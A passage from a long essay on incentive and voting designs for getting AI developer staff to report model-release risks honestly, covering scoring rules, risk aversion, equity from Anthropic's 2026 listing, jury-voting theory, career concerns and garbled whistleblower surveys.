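The developer can still learn how strong her evidence is. The formula multiplies her odds of an incident by k, so k cancels out when the developer divides the odds in one of her reports by the odds in another. With k at 0.5, she would report 2.6% before testing the model and 8.4% after a worrying signal. The odds rise by a factor of 3.5, as they would if she reported her true beliefs, and the developer can apply that factor to its own estimate. This works only if someone asks her for the first report before she looks at the model and nothing else that affects k changes between the two reports.

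The developer can avoid most of the problem by scoring her forecast of an outside red-team test, as suggested earlier, because it then pays her before any disaster. A dollar is worth about the same to her whether or not the red team finds a flaw.

### Risk-averse staff

Even if an incident doesn't change the value of money, most people prefer a certain sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* gives the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100 × (1 − squared error). An honest forecast earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A forecast of 50% earns 75 for certain, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50%.

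The same preference would make staff overstate small risks. Suppose the developer pays $100,000 × (1 − squared error), and an employee would accept $38,000 instead of a coin toss for $100,000. Under exponential utility, the model of risk aversion used in the paper, she would report 24% when she believed the risk was 15.6% after a worrying signal, and 4.7% when she believed it was 1.9% after a clean one. If money were also worth half as much to her after an incident, that would lower her reports, and the two errors would almost cancel. She would then report about 15.6% after the worrying signal, and the developer couldn't tell whether she had reported her belief or her errors had offset each other.

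If the developer knows her degree of risk aversion, θ, it can correct the payments. Under exponential utility she wants the average of e^(−θs) to be as small as possible, where s is her payment. The developer can therefore choose payments that satisfy

e^(−θs) = a + b(r − x)²

where a and b are positive constants and x is 1 after an incident and 0 otherwise. The right-hand side is smallest on average when r equals p, for the same reason as with the ordinary Brier penalty.

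However, a developer rarely knows how much risk each employee will tolerate. The paper proves that a rule that must work for every degree of risk aversion can reveal almost nothing except which outcome the employee thinks is more likely. Forecasts of 2% and 16% would earn the same payment, so the developer would learn no more than it did from the lowest answer in the Opus 4.6 survey, which covered everything below 50%.

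Another approach is to pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. An employee with a Brier penalty of 0.04 would get a 96% chance of winning $50,000. In theory, she wants the highest chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk. But in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2022), David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson found that people who received information about these incentives gave false reports more often, usually by moving their answers towards the middle of the scale. The prize would also be worth less after a catastrophe, so this method doesn't remove k.

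### Limits on what an employer can pay or take

Some of the earlier designs would require an employee to pay the company millions of dollars after an incident. Few people could pay that much, and employment law restricts what an employer may recover. California's Labor Code bars employers from taking back wages they have already paid. In the United Kingdom, the Employment Rights Act 1996 generally prohibits deductions from wages unless a law, the contract or the worker's written consent allows them.

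A developer can avoid charging employees for inaccurate forecasts by paying a large reward and reducing it for inaccuracy, but asking for forecasts then becomes expensive. If three employees' Brier scores are each weighted at $8 million, the developer would pay almost $24 million for a set of accurate forecasts.

With a smaller budget, it can concentrate the incentive where it matters for the decision. Suppose no payment can be negative or exceed $50,000, and the developer will eventually learn whether the model is flawed. Under the Brier score, an employee who believes the risk is 15% loses only $125 on average by reporting 10%. The developer could instead offer a choice between two bets:

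- "Below 10%" pays $5,556 if the model is sound.
- "Above 10%" pays $50,000 if it is flawed.

The bets are equally good for someone who puts the risk at exactly 10%. For an employee who puts it at 15%, the honest choice is worth $7,500 and the other $4,722, so lying now costs her almost $2,800. But the developer no longer learns whether her estimate is 15% or 70%. As with bets in an internal market, the employee must also have no influence over how the question is settled.

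*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* finds a similar trade-off when an expert must spend time or money to learn anything. When payments are limited to a fixed range, the rule that gives the strongest incentive to investigate treats all reports below the prior alike, and all reports above it alike. A company with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between motivating a thorough investigation and rewarding a precise answer.

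### Wealth

In a mechanism that adds up what people would pay, such as the pivotal mechanism, an employee's influence depends on her wealth as well as on how strongly she feels. Suppose two employees are equally worried about a release, and each would give up 1% of her wealth to stop it. The one with $100 million would pay $1 million and the one with $1 million would pay $10,000, so the first counts as much as 100 people like the second.

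Gaps this large exist at AI developers. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at an offer price of $83. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* cites an estimate by Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, that about 600 employees held equity worth more than $100 million, while about 4% of the staff held less than $1 million. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the number of employees above $100 million at 400 or more. The research firm Sacra estimates lower staff wealth overall. Hill's and Sacra's figures come from models, because Anthropic's filing doesn't disclose individual payouts.

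These differences have little to do with who knows most about a model. The filing shows that options granted through 2023 let employees buy shares at an average of 52 cents, and Anthropic also gave equity to administrative staff. An administrative assistant who joined early could easily outbid a security engineer who found the flaw but joined last month.

Accuracy payments also have less effect on wealthy staff. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) divides the value of all outstanding options and stock units at the offer price by the company's 5,300 employees and gets almost $44 million each. Subtracting the cost of exercising the options leaves about $43 million. If holding back a model lowered the share price by 1%, an employee with that average holding would lose roughly $430,000. A $10,000 accuracy bonus would hardly affect her report, although it might matter a great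 deal to a recent hire.

### Offers that people refuse

An employee who thinks a release could kill people may refuse to name a sum that would make it acceptable. The pivotal mechanism can't count a refusal, and offering her more money may make matters worse.

In 1993, before a Swiss referendum, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed people living near a proposed nuclear waste site at Wolfenschiessen. As they reported in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), 50.8% said they would accept the site. When the question included compensation of roughly $2,200 to $6,500 per person a year, acceptance fell to 24.6%. When interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused it, only one person accepted. Few respondents said they saw a larger payment as a sign of greater danger. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that payment had displaced a sense of civic duty, an effect economists call crowding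 out.

Those answers were hypothetical, and a real vote in South Korea had the opposite result. In 2005 the government offered 300 billion won, about $300 million at the time, to the community that would host a store for low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste. Four places competed, and 89.5% of voters in the winning city, Gyeongju, were in favour. The offer went to the community rather than to individuals, which may have made it look less like a bribe.

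Fines can also change what people think they owe each other. *A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000) describes a 20-week study of ten day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for collecting a child at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents rose to about twice its earlier level and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine in week 17. Parents apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

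But fines often work as intended. *The Impact of Personal Experience on Behavior* (Michael Haselhuhn and colleagues, 2012) found that video-rental customers who had paid a late fee were more likely to return later rentals on time. Larger fees had a larger effect, but the effect faded quickly.

Studies of blood donation have similarly mixed results. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) offered students in Gothenburg about $7 to take the health examination required of new donors. The share of women who agreed fell from 52% to 30%, while the offer had no significant effect on men. When the students could give the money to charity, the women's rate returned to 53%. But in a 2013 review, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim found that 18 of 19 incentives tested in the field increased donations.

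Money therefore doesn't reliably displace a sense of duty, but a developer has reason to be careful about charging staff small amounts to object to a release. An employee who would have raised a concern out of duty may decide it isn't worth the charge, and one who wants a hold for her own convenience may feel entitled to buy it. Letting staff give their accuracy payments to charity could make the payments more acceptable, as it did in Gothenburg.

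### Harm that company shares leave out

The pivotal mechanism counts harm to the public only if participants would pay to prevent it. Leaving that harm out can change the decision. In the running example, an incident costs the developer 90. If it also costs outsiders 900, releasing is worth 10(1 − p) − 990p to the developer and outsiders combined, and the break-even risk falls from 10% to 1%.

Paying staff in company shares leaves out this harm too. Shares give employees part of the developer's payoff, which, as explained earlier, is the one form of pay that never rewards an adviser for recommending a worse option for the developer. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. If the whole company is worth 40 in the example's units, an incident can cost shareholders at most 40, so they gain on average from any release with a risk below 20%. The developer's own bar is 10%,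 because it is based on the full loss of 90.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have legal duties beyond making money for shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, says it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people materially affected by its conduct and its stated public purpose. This duty may affect the board's decisions, but it does not make the value of an employee's shares fall by the amount of harm that outsiders suffer.

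### What Anthropic's listing changed

The listing gave staff holdings a public price that changes by the minute. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17. If an employee had the average number of options and stock units, about 528,000, their value fell by $7.6 million that day, though she could not yet sell many of those shares.

Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the company's first results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a 10b5-1 plan, a written agreement that sets the number of shares, the price and the date of a sale in advance. They must wait at least 30 days after making a plan before they can sell, and many must wait 60. IT之家's *卖股票必须提前 30 天写书面计划*, a Chinese account of Business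 Insider's reporting, adds that staff can set up plans only during five-day windows around quarterly results. The co-founders and the largest holders face restrictions of up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

These rules make shares a somewhat better incentive for honest assessment. An engineer who discovers a flaw can't sell before anyone else hears about it, so she still owns most of her shares when the harm becomes public. Mint also reports that the policy should let executives discuss sensitive information with staff more openly. An alarming test result at a listed company may be inside information, and without such plans the company would have more reason to keep it from the people who could interpret it.

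A known sale date creates a different problem, because an employee who plans to sell in March gains if the company launches a model in February and discovers its flaws in April. Many of her colleagues would share that interest, since Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* calculates from the prospectus that up to 1.7 billion shares could become eligible for sale on the second full trading day after the 2026 annual results. A developer could reduce this pressure by avoiding major release decisions in the weeks before such a date. Intelligize points out that the plans also don't stop an employee from betting on a launch date in an outside prediction market.

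### Cash or shares for risk evaluators

Some people who work on AI safety have proposed paying risk evaluators entirely in cash. AI companies pay most staff partly in equity, including those who judge whether a model is safe to release, and that equity would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models. An evaluator who warns that a model is unsafe may therefore lose a lot of money. Similarly, US rules bar financial auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit.

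The main objection is that a warning is more credible when the speaker loses something by giving it. Evaluators who own shares are also ordinary members of the company, so colleagues may be more willing to accept a painful decision from them than from a separate group with different interests.

The running example shows when this objection is correct. Suppose one evaluator examines the model, and executives think there is a 50% chance that she would call for a hold whatever she saw, because a release would leave her worse off by 9 in the example's units. Otherwise, she has the same bar for release as the developer and reports honestly. A warning then raises the executives' risk estimate from 5% to only 6.9%, so they release the model. If she also has shares that would earn her 3 from a release, she will warn only if she has seen a worrying signal, whichever kind of evaluator she is. Her warning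 then raises the estimate to 15.6%, so the executives hold the release.

Any gain from her shares between about 1 and 5.6 would have this effect. Above 5.6, an evaluator with the same bar for release as the developer would want the release even after a worrying signal, so she would say nothing. Shares make warnings more credible by discouraging some of them, but a large holding also discourages warnings that the developer needs. Average holdings are in the tens of millions of dollars, so silence seems the greater danger. An evaluator can also earn credibility without losing money if others can repeat her test.

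Supporters of cash pay add that the company should base its response on the evidence, preferably under rules it set beforehand, rather than on how much the speaker sacrificed. Some of them doubt that companies will do this, but still favour cash. Neither side has data comparing evaluators paid in cash with those paid in shares.

Anthropic has applied the principle to the people who choose most of its board. Its registration statement describes the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust as "financially disinterested", and the special shares they use to elect directors have no economic rights. The same document sets out a class of employee shares with limited votes and no economic rights, but employees hold these in addition to their ordinary equity.

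Changing an evaluator's salary would not remove the shares she already owns, and the sale restrictions would slow any sale. The company could buy the shares from her if the restrictions and securities law allowed it. Buying out 50 evaluators with average holdings would cost about $2.2 billion at the offer price. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026. A company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, since a researcher who spends six months on safety tests and expects to return to a job paid in shares still has a reason to protect the share price.

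## Votes, vetoes and thresholds without payments

Voting involves no money, so it avoids the difficulties described in the previous section. It also suits a choice between two options, such as releasing a model or holding it. Suppose a company releases a model if at least a set number of panel members vote for release. A vote for release can never turn a release into a hold, so a member who wants the release has no reason to vote against it, however the others vote. Under private values, honest voting is therefore a dominant strategy, whether the company requires one vote for release, a majority or all of them.

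A third option removes this guarantee. Suppose nine panel members choose between a full launch, a restricted launch and a hold, and the option with the most votes wins. Four prefer the full launch, three prefer the hold, and two prefer the restricted launch but would rather have a hold than a full launch. If everyone votes honestly, the full launch wins with four votes. If the two who want a restricted launch vote for the hold instead, the hold wins five to four, which they prefer to a full launch.

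Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that other voting rules have this problem too. Suppose a rule doesn't use chance, lets voters rank the options in any order, and allows at least three options to win. Then somebody will sometimes gain by voting dishonestly, unless one voter always gets her way.

But staff may not rank the launch options in every possible order. If nobody considers the restricted launch the worst of the three, the company can arrange the options from most to least cautious, ask each person for her favourite and choose the middle answer. In the example, the fifth of the nine answers is the restricted launch. Someone who wants a full launch can change that result only by naming a more cautious option, which would move it further from what she wants.

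### When voting beats charging people

A vote does not measure how strongly people feel. In the earlier example, a release was worth +40 to the product manager, +30 to the engineer and −60 to the researcher. If the researcher stood to lose 100 instead, the majority would still vote for release, and the three would lose 30 in total. The pivotal mechanism would hold the model and charge the researcher 70 for changing the decision. If that money is lost to the group, the three lose 70 in total, so even here they do better with the vote.

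Drexl and Kleiner (2018), in *Why Voting?*, look for the rule that gives a group the highest average welfare after subtracting any money the group loses. The rule must make honesty a dominant strategy, treat everyone's reports alike, need no outside money and give nobody a reason to abstain. They show that if people's values are independent and very strong feelings are rare enough, the best such rule is a vote with a suitable threshold. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all meet the second condition.

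In their two-person example, each person's value for the proposal is equally likely to be anywhere between −3 and +3. If the group knew everyone's values, it would gain 1 on average. With a vote that requires both to agree, it gains 0.75. The pivotal mechanism always leads to the better decision, but its charges reduce the group's gain to 0.5.

The company can't solve this by refunding the charges. Whatever a person's colleagues report, she could report a number that would leave nobody pivotal, for example by matching the most enthusiastic colleague when the others already favour release. The company would then collect nothing and have nothing to refund. Her refund can't depend on her own report, so it must be zero whatever she reports.

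The best threshold depends on how strongly each side feels on average. If supporters gain G and opponents lose L, the proposal should need at least this many votes out of n:

n × L / (G + L)

Suppose there are ten voters, and supporters would gain 10 each on average while opponents would lose 30. Total gains equal total losses at 7.5 supporters, so the company should require eight votes. With only seven supporters, they would gain 70 in total, while the three opponents would lose 90.

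Voting loses this advantage when a few people have much more at stake than everyone else, as may be true of employees with large shareholdings. In the clearest such case, Drexl and Kleiner find the pivotal mechanism is best. A rule that uses chance can also beat a vote. With four people whose values are again between −3 and +3, the best vote yields 1.125, while the earlier scheme, which ignores one person at random and gives her what the others pay, yields about 1.22. And if the employer keeps the charges, nothing is wasted.

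### Voting on shared evidence

These results assume private values. In the running example, three employees have no personal stake and share the developer's 10% bar, but each has seen only one signal about the risk. Suppose each votes "hold" if her signal is worrying and "release" if it is clean. The developer can require one, two or three hold votes to stop the release.

| Hold votes needed | Chance of releasing a flawed model | Chance of holding a sound model | Average value per decision |
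|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 48.8% | +4.7 |
| 2 | 21.6% | 10.4% | +7.5 |
| 3 | 65.7% | 0.8% | +6.5 |

A one-person veto catches almost every flawed model but also stops nearly half of the sound ones. If all staff vote according to their own signals, the veto gives the developer slightly less than the +5 it would get by ignoring them and always releasing.

But staff who think carefully will not vote by their signals under a veto. A worried employee's vote matters only if both colleagues vote to release. If they vote by their signals, neither saw anything worrying, so the pooled risk is 2.5%. She wants a release at that risk, so she votes for it despite her own signal.

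If a hold needs all three votes, an employee with a clean signal can change the result only when both colleagues vote to hold. In that case both must be worried, which puts the risk at 19.5% even with her clean signal, so she votes to hold too.

Majority rule is the same as the earlier two-report rule, so a staff member whose colleagues vote by their signals does best to vote by hers.

David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that voters who want the same thing may still have reason to vote against their own evidence. Voting by one's signal is an equilibrium only if the number of votes required equals the number of signals that would justify the decision if the group pooled its evidence. In the running example, the two-vote rule works if everyone's bar is between 2.5% and 19.5%. For a bar between 0.3% and 2.5%, the right rule is the one-person veto. Counting the harm to outsiders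 described earlier would lower the break-even risk to 1%. If the developer and its staff did so, a worried employee would use her veto even if she expected both colleagues to have clean signals.

### How a veto can make both errors more common

In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) applied this reasoning to juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror with evidence of innocence can change the result only if everyone else votes to convict, so she may decide that the others are right. They found that under the unanimity rule, the probabilities of convicting the innocent and of acquitting the guilty can both be high, and that a larger jury may convict innocent defendants more often.

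Letting any one employee veto a release has the same structure, because the release then needs everyone's agreement. With a 10% bar, a worried employee can't always vote to release in equilibrium either. If her colleagues always voted to release, she would learn nothing from their votes, and she would want to stop the release because her own estimate, 15.6%, is above the bar. In the equilibrium where all three employees follow the same strategy, a worried employee votes to release about 59% of the time. The developer then releases 36% of flawed models and holds 23% of sound ones. Both error rates are higher than under majority rule.

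When any one of ten examiners can veto a release, the share of flawed models released rises to 46%, because each worried examiner relies even more on the others to object. If the developer instead required five votes to hold a model and everyone voted according to their own signal, it would release about 5% of flawed models and hold 3% of sound ones.

The employees could also follow different strategies. If everyone knows that Ann will veto the release whenever she is worried and that the other two will always vote to release, none of them gains by changing strategy. The developer then releases 30% of flawed models and holds 20% of sound ones. It does better than when all three follow the same strategy, but its decision depends only on Ann's evidence.

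### Talking before the vote

Jurors and release panels usually talk before they vote. If all three employees first say what they saw, they can pool their evidence and agree on the decision, so the number of votes the developer requires no longer matters. An employee who shares the 10% bar has no reason to lie in this discussion.

Peter Coughlan's working paper *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) identifies conditions under which jurors vote sincerely if they can communicate or if a split vote leads to a mistrial. Under those conditions, unanimity performs better than any other voting rule. A developer could imitate a mistrial by ordering more tests after a split vote. A worried employee's vote would then also matter when both her colleagues were worried, which would give her a reason to vote to hold.

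Interests don't have to match exactly for discussion to work. In the running example, any employee with a bar between 2.5% and 19.5% wants a hold when at least two signals are worrying and a release otherwise. If she values outcomes as the developer does, her personal stake in a release can range from about −7.5 to +9.5 without changing this.

A colleague outside this range can cause others to stay silent, especially if everyone has a veto. Suppose Cara's bar is 1%, so she vetoes a release if she learns of even one worrying signal. Ann has a 10% bar and has seen a worrying signal. If she mentions it, Cara stops the release in every case. If Ann says nothing, Cara still stops it whenever either of the other two has seen a worrying signal, and the release goes ahead only if Ann's signal is the only worrying one. Ann wants that result, so she keeps quiet.

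Under majority rule, Cara's caution no longer keeps Ann from reporting a worrying signal. If Ann's is the only one, Cara will vote to hold, but the other two will vote to release. Cara still has a reason to exaggerate what she has seen.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006) similarly found that when group members are unsure of each other's preferences, unanimity makes it harder than majority rule does to get everyone to share evidence. Feddersen had told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

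### Laboratory juries

In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested whether people vote against their own evidence. The experimenters chose one of two jars, one representing guilt and the other innocence, and groups of three or six people had to decide which had been chosen. Each person drew a ball whose colour indicated the right jar 70% of the time.

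When conviction had to be unanimous and the subjects couldn't communicate, 36% of those in groups of three and 48% of those in groups of six voted to convict after seeing a sign of innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model predicted 31% and 65%, so people voted strategically, but those in groups of six did so less than predicted.

The model did worse at predicting group decisions. Unanimous juries convicted the innocent less often than majority juries did, contrary to the theory. Under unanimity, a wrong conviction needs every vote, so small departures from the predicted behaviour can have a large effect. If everyone with a sign of guilt votes to convict, along with 65% of those with a sign of innocence, a jury of six convicts an innocent defendant about 19% of the time. Lowering the 65% to 48% cuts that rate to about 7%. A veto may therefore protect against bad releases better than the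 equilibrium calculation suggests.

*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries and a higher standard of proof than earlier studies and also found less strategic voting than the model predicts. Unlike these jurors, members of a release panel cannot be told how reliable their signals are. Li and Suzuki (2015) withheld this information from their subjects in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, and the subjects still voted strategically.

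In an experiment published in 2011, Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv had groups of nine decide by simple majority, two-thirds majority or unanimity, and in some sessions let the members exchange messages freely first. Without discussion, the rules led to significantly different results. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule, because people mostly shared what they had seen. This held even in groups whose members had conflicting interests.

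These results support letting a panel talk before it votes. However, speaking openly is riskier for staff than for laboratory subjects, because staff have to keep working with the person whose launch they opposed.

### The order of votes at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on whether to approve new drugs. Members used to vote one after another, but in 2007 the agency began moving to simultaneous votes because it worried that later voters were following earlier ones. After voting, members state how they voted and explain why, so the votes aren't secret.

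Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord estimated from votes cast under the old procedure that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if enough earlier voters had disagreed with it, but that only about 9% of votes changed for this reason. They couldn't observe private assessments, so these figures depend on their statistical model. Following earlier votes isn't always a mistake, because they can contain real information.

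Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione showed in 2000 that, in theory, voting in turn can produce the same equilibrium that Feddersen and Pesendorfer found for simultaneous votes. Each voter should consider only the cases in which her vote will decide the result. In practice, people may instead vote for whatever looks best at the time.

Suppose, in the running example, that two hold votes stop the release and employees vote in turn, each using her own signal and the votes already cast. If Ann has a clean signal and votes to release, a worried colleague who votes next puts the risk at 6.5% and votes to release too. That settles the decision, so the third employee's evidence can't affect it. Compared with employees voting on their own signals alone, the chance of releasing a flawed model rises from 21.6% to 36.3%, while the chance of holding a sound one falls from 10.4% to 7.2%. The developer can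 prevent this by having everyone write down what they have seen before anyone speaks.

### Showing strength of feeling without money

Some voting rules let people show how much they care by giving up influence over other decisions instead of paying. Under storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, each member gets one vote per decision and can save it for later. Suppose the researcher cares little about the first two decisions but would lose a lot from the third. She can save her votes and cast all three against the third, outvoting two colleagues who cast one each. In experiments by Casella, Andrew Gelman and Palfrey, people didn't follow the equilibrium strategy exactly, but groups still gained almost as much as the theory predicted.

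Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 how to link many similar decisions. The organizer estimates how often each person can be expected to feel strongly and limits their strong claims to that number. If a researcher is expected to object strongly to two launches in ten, she may do so only twice in ten launches. Exaggerating an objection to one launch leaves her with fewer strong objections for the others, so she does best to save them for the launches she minds most. As the number of independent decisions grows, the results approach the best possible ones.

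In quadratic voting, associated with the economist Glen Weyl, a person who casts v votes on an issue spends v² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, and ten take 100. Each additional vote takes more credits than the last, so someone who cares twice as much should cast about twice as many votes. If the product manager, engineer and researcher value the release at +40, +30 and −100, and cast 4, 3 and 10 votes, the hold wins by ten to seven. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used this method to rank more than 100 bills, with 100 credits for each member.

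All three methods work only if people also care about the other decisions. If the company votes on only one release and leftover credits are worthless, the product manager, engineer and researcher will each spend all 100 credits on ten votes, and the release will win by 20 to 10, just as it would in an ordinary majority vote. The same happens if one release matters far more than anything else on the list or if an employee expects to leave before the next vote.

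The decisions also have to be similar enough for the organizer to set fair limits. This is a serious problem if the developer limits warnings about risk as well as expressions of personal preference. In the running example, an examiner sees a worrying signal for 22.5% of models. If the developer allows her two warnings per ten models, she will see more than two worrying signals in about 40% of groups of ten and will have to suppress at least one. Warning about one dangerous model shouldn't prevent her from warning about another.

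Repeated decisions don't guarantee an improvement over ordinary votes either. Drexl and Kleiner (2014) show in *Preference Intensities in Repeated Collective Decision-Making* that simple voting is often still best for two-person committees, however patient the members are.

A company that faces only one decision can measure how strongly staff feel by making it take effort to object. It could, for example, require a 20-page memo from anyone who wants a hold, so that only people who care a lot would write one. Kwiek points out in *Efficient Voting with Penalties* that such penalties can reveal how strongly voters feel, but nobody receives what the voter gives up. The memo is at least useful if it contains evidence.

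### An adviser who always wants a release

A product manager may know whether the model is flawed but want it released either way. As with cheap talk, she will give whichever answer makes release more likely, so without payments even a binding rule can't make flawed models less likely to be released than sound ones. In the running example, the developer therefore can't average more than the +5 it would get by releasing without asking her.

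A decision with more possible settings leaves some room for improvement. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, considers an adviser who always wants a higher number on a continuous scale, such as the share of customers who get access to a model. The decision-maker may announce a rule in advance, and the adviser may respond in whatever way is worst for the decision-maker.

A decision-maker who always follows a rule for acting on an adviser's answers can't be sure of learning anything from her. To make her willing to tell the truth, the rule must leave her equally happy with every answer, and then she loses nothing by answering at random. Iakovlev shows that the decision-maker can do better by following the rule most of the time and using his own judgment otherwise.

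In his simplest example, the developer tosses a coin after the product manager answers "sound" or "flawed". On heads, the developer gives all customers access after "sound" and none after "flawed". On tails, an executive does what he thinks best given her answer. She will use both answers only if the executive cancels out the heads rule by giving everyone access after "flawed" and nobody after "sound". He will do this only if he is certain that she is saying the opposite of the truth. In the only equilibrium in which she uses both answers, she therefore always says the opposite of the truth, which reveals everything to the executive.

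On heads, this developer gives everyone access to a flawed model. It can reduce the damage by using the rule more often, because customer access then needs to differ less between the two answers. If it follows the rule 99% of the time, a difference of about one percentage point is enough.

The rule can still use the information if the two sides value risk differently. In another of Iakovlev's examples, an auditor scores a bank that wants a high score but dislikes risk. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the bank has high standards. Under full commitment, the auditor's best rule gives a bank that claims high standards a one-in-three chance of the top score, and otherwise zero. A bank that admits to low standards gets one-ninth of the maximum score for certain. The bank is equally happy with either, so it has no reason to lie. The auditor's average payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.67 because better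 banks get higher scores on average.

The guaranteed gains can be smaller. In an example about insurance, the insurer gets about 0.21 without communication and 0.27 in the best case under full commitment. With partial commitment and a yes-or-no question, it can guarantee itself about 0.23. Even this guarantee assumes that the adviser doesn't give the same answer every time, as a product manager who always says "sound" would. The developer would probably learn more by asking her for test records that someone else can check.

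## Fear of reprisal and harm to careers

An employee who votes against a launch or forecasts trouble may also worry about how managers will treat her afterwards. If she expects to lose a promotion for warning them, she has another stake in what she reports. The employer creates this stake, as it does a launch bonus, but this one depends on what others know she said, not on whether the company launches.

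Even a small expected cost can keep a worried employee quiet. Under the two-report rule in the running example, her report changes the decision only if exactly one colleague is also worried, and she puts the chance of that at 34%. In that case her report saves the developer 9.5 units, so it is worth about 3.2 units on average. If one unit is $1 million and she bears a thousandth of the developer's gains and losses, speaking up is worth about $3,200 to her. A 1% chance of losing $500,000 in shares she has not yet earned outweighs that, because it is an expected loss of $5,000.

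### Agreeing with the manager and looking competent

Concern for their careers can distort what staff report even if nobody threatens them. Canice Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) considers a firm with no objective measure of an employee's work. Her manager judges it by comparing her findings with his own, and she has some idea of what he found. Her best strategy is therefore to report what she thinks his opinion is.

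Suppose a staff member's own evidence points to a risk of 16%, but she has heard that the manager thinks it is about 4%. If she gives his view three-quarters of the weight, she reports 7%. He may take this as independent support for a release, although her estimate mostly reflects his own opinion.

Stronger rewards make an employee investigate harder, but they also give her more reason to agree with her manager. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to tie pay less closely to managers' assessments of their staff, accepting less effort in return for more honesty. It would also help to have staff write down their estimates before hearing the manager's view, as with votes taken in turn.

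Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, in *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006), study experts who want to appear well informed. The running example shows the problem if half of the examiners are skilled and half are not. Skilled examiners see a worrying signal with probability 0.9 if the flaw exists and 0.1 if it doesn't. For the others, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3. (The averages are still 0.7 and 0.2.) Nobody knows who is skilled, including the examiners themselves. If management takes reports at face value and later learns whether the flaw exists, it will estimate the chance that an examiner is skilled as follows:

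| Her report | Flaw exists | No flaw |
|---|---|---|
| "Worried" | 64% | 25% |
| "Fine" | 17% | 56% |

Most warnings about rare dangers turn out to be false alarms, even when the employee was right to give them. A worried employee thinks the flaw is only 15.6% likely, so she expects an average rating of 31% if she says she is worried and 50% if she says "fine". A warning would help her reputation only if she thought the risk was at least about 40%. Everyone therefore says "fine", and a manager who understands this learns nothing from their answers.

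The opposite bias is also possible. Ottaviani and Sørensen's work on professional forecasters found that a contest that rewards the most accurate forecast encourages people to exaggerate how far they differ from the consensus, because a winner has to stand out.

### Why a silent channel is hard to interpret

Many companies have a hotline for concerns, but a lack of calls may mean that nothing is wrong or that people are afraid. Suppose the prior risk of a flaw is 5%, and five employees would know about it if it existed. If each would report it with probability 10%, there would still be a 59% chance of no calls if the flaw existed, and a lack of calls would lower the estimated risk only to 3%. If each would report it with probability 90%, a lack of calls would practically rule the flaw out.

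In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel analyse a wrongdoer who threatens a potential informant in advance. If the authorities act only after a complaint, he can infer from any action that she complained, and punish her only then. If they sometimes act without a complaint, he must either punish people who kept quiet or let some informants go unpunished. His threat becomes harder to carry out and less effective, because silence no longer guarantees safety.

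The authorities should therefore respond less strongly to complaints and sometimes investigate without one. A developer could order extra tests for a random share of releases, so that an extra test would not reveal that somebody had objected.

### Recording false concerns on purpose

A survey can create the same doubt by altering some of the answers. Suppose a computer records every "concern" correctly but changes 25% of "no concern" answers to "concern", and all staff know this. Nobody can then be sure that an employee with a recorded concern actually expressed one.

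The company can still estimate how many people are worried. If t is the true share, the recorded share is t + 0.25(1 − t). If the company records concerns for 40% of staff, then

t = (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 20%

Half of the recorded concerns are genuine, and the other half come from the computer.

In an older method, randomized response, the respondent tosses a coin herself and says "yes" on heads whatever the truth. A frightened employee can ignore the coin and say "no", so in theory the method works no better than a direct question. If a computer randomly changes some answers instead, she cannot undo the changes. In laboratory experiments, Chassang and Christian Zehnder found that this second method got more information from people than direct questions did. Randomized response also worked much better than the theory predicted, at least until people learned how others were playing.

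Laura Boudreau, Chassang, Ada González-Torres and Rachel Heath tested garbling in the field in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023). Working with a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh, they surveyed workers by phone about harassment and randomly varied the survey design. Some workers answered direct questions. For others, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, and the researchers corrected the totals afterwards.

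| Type of behaviour | Reported under direct questions | Increase with garbling | Resulting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 290% | about 6% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 271% | about 7% |
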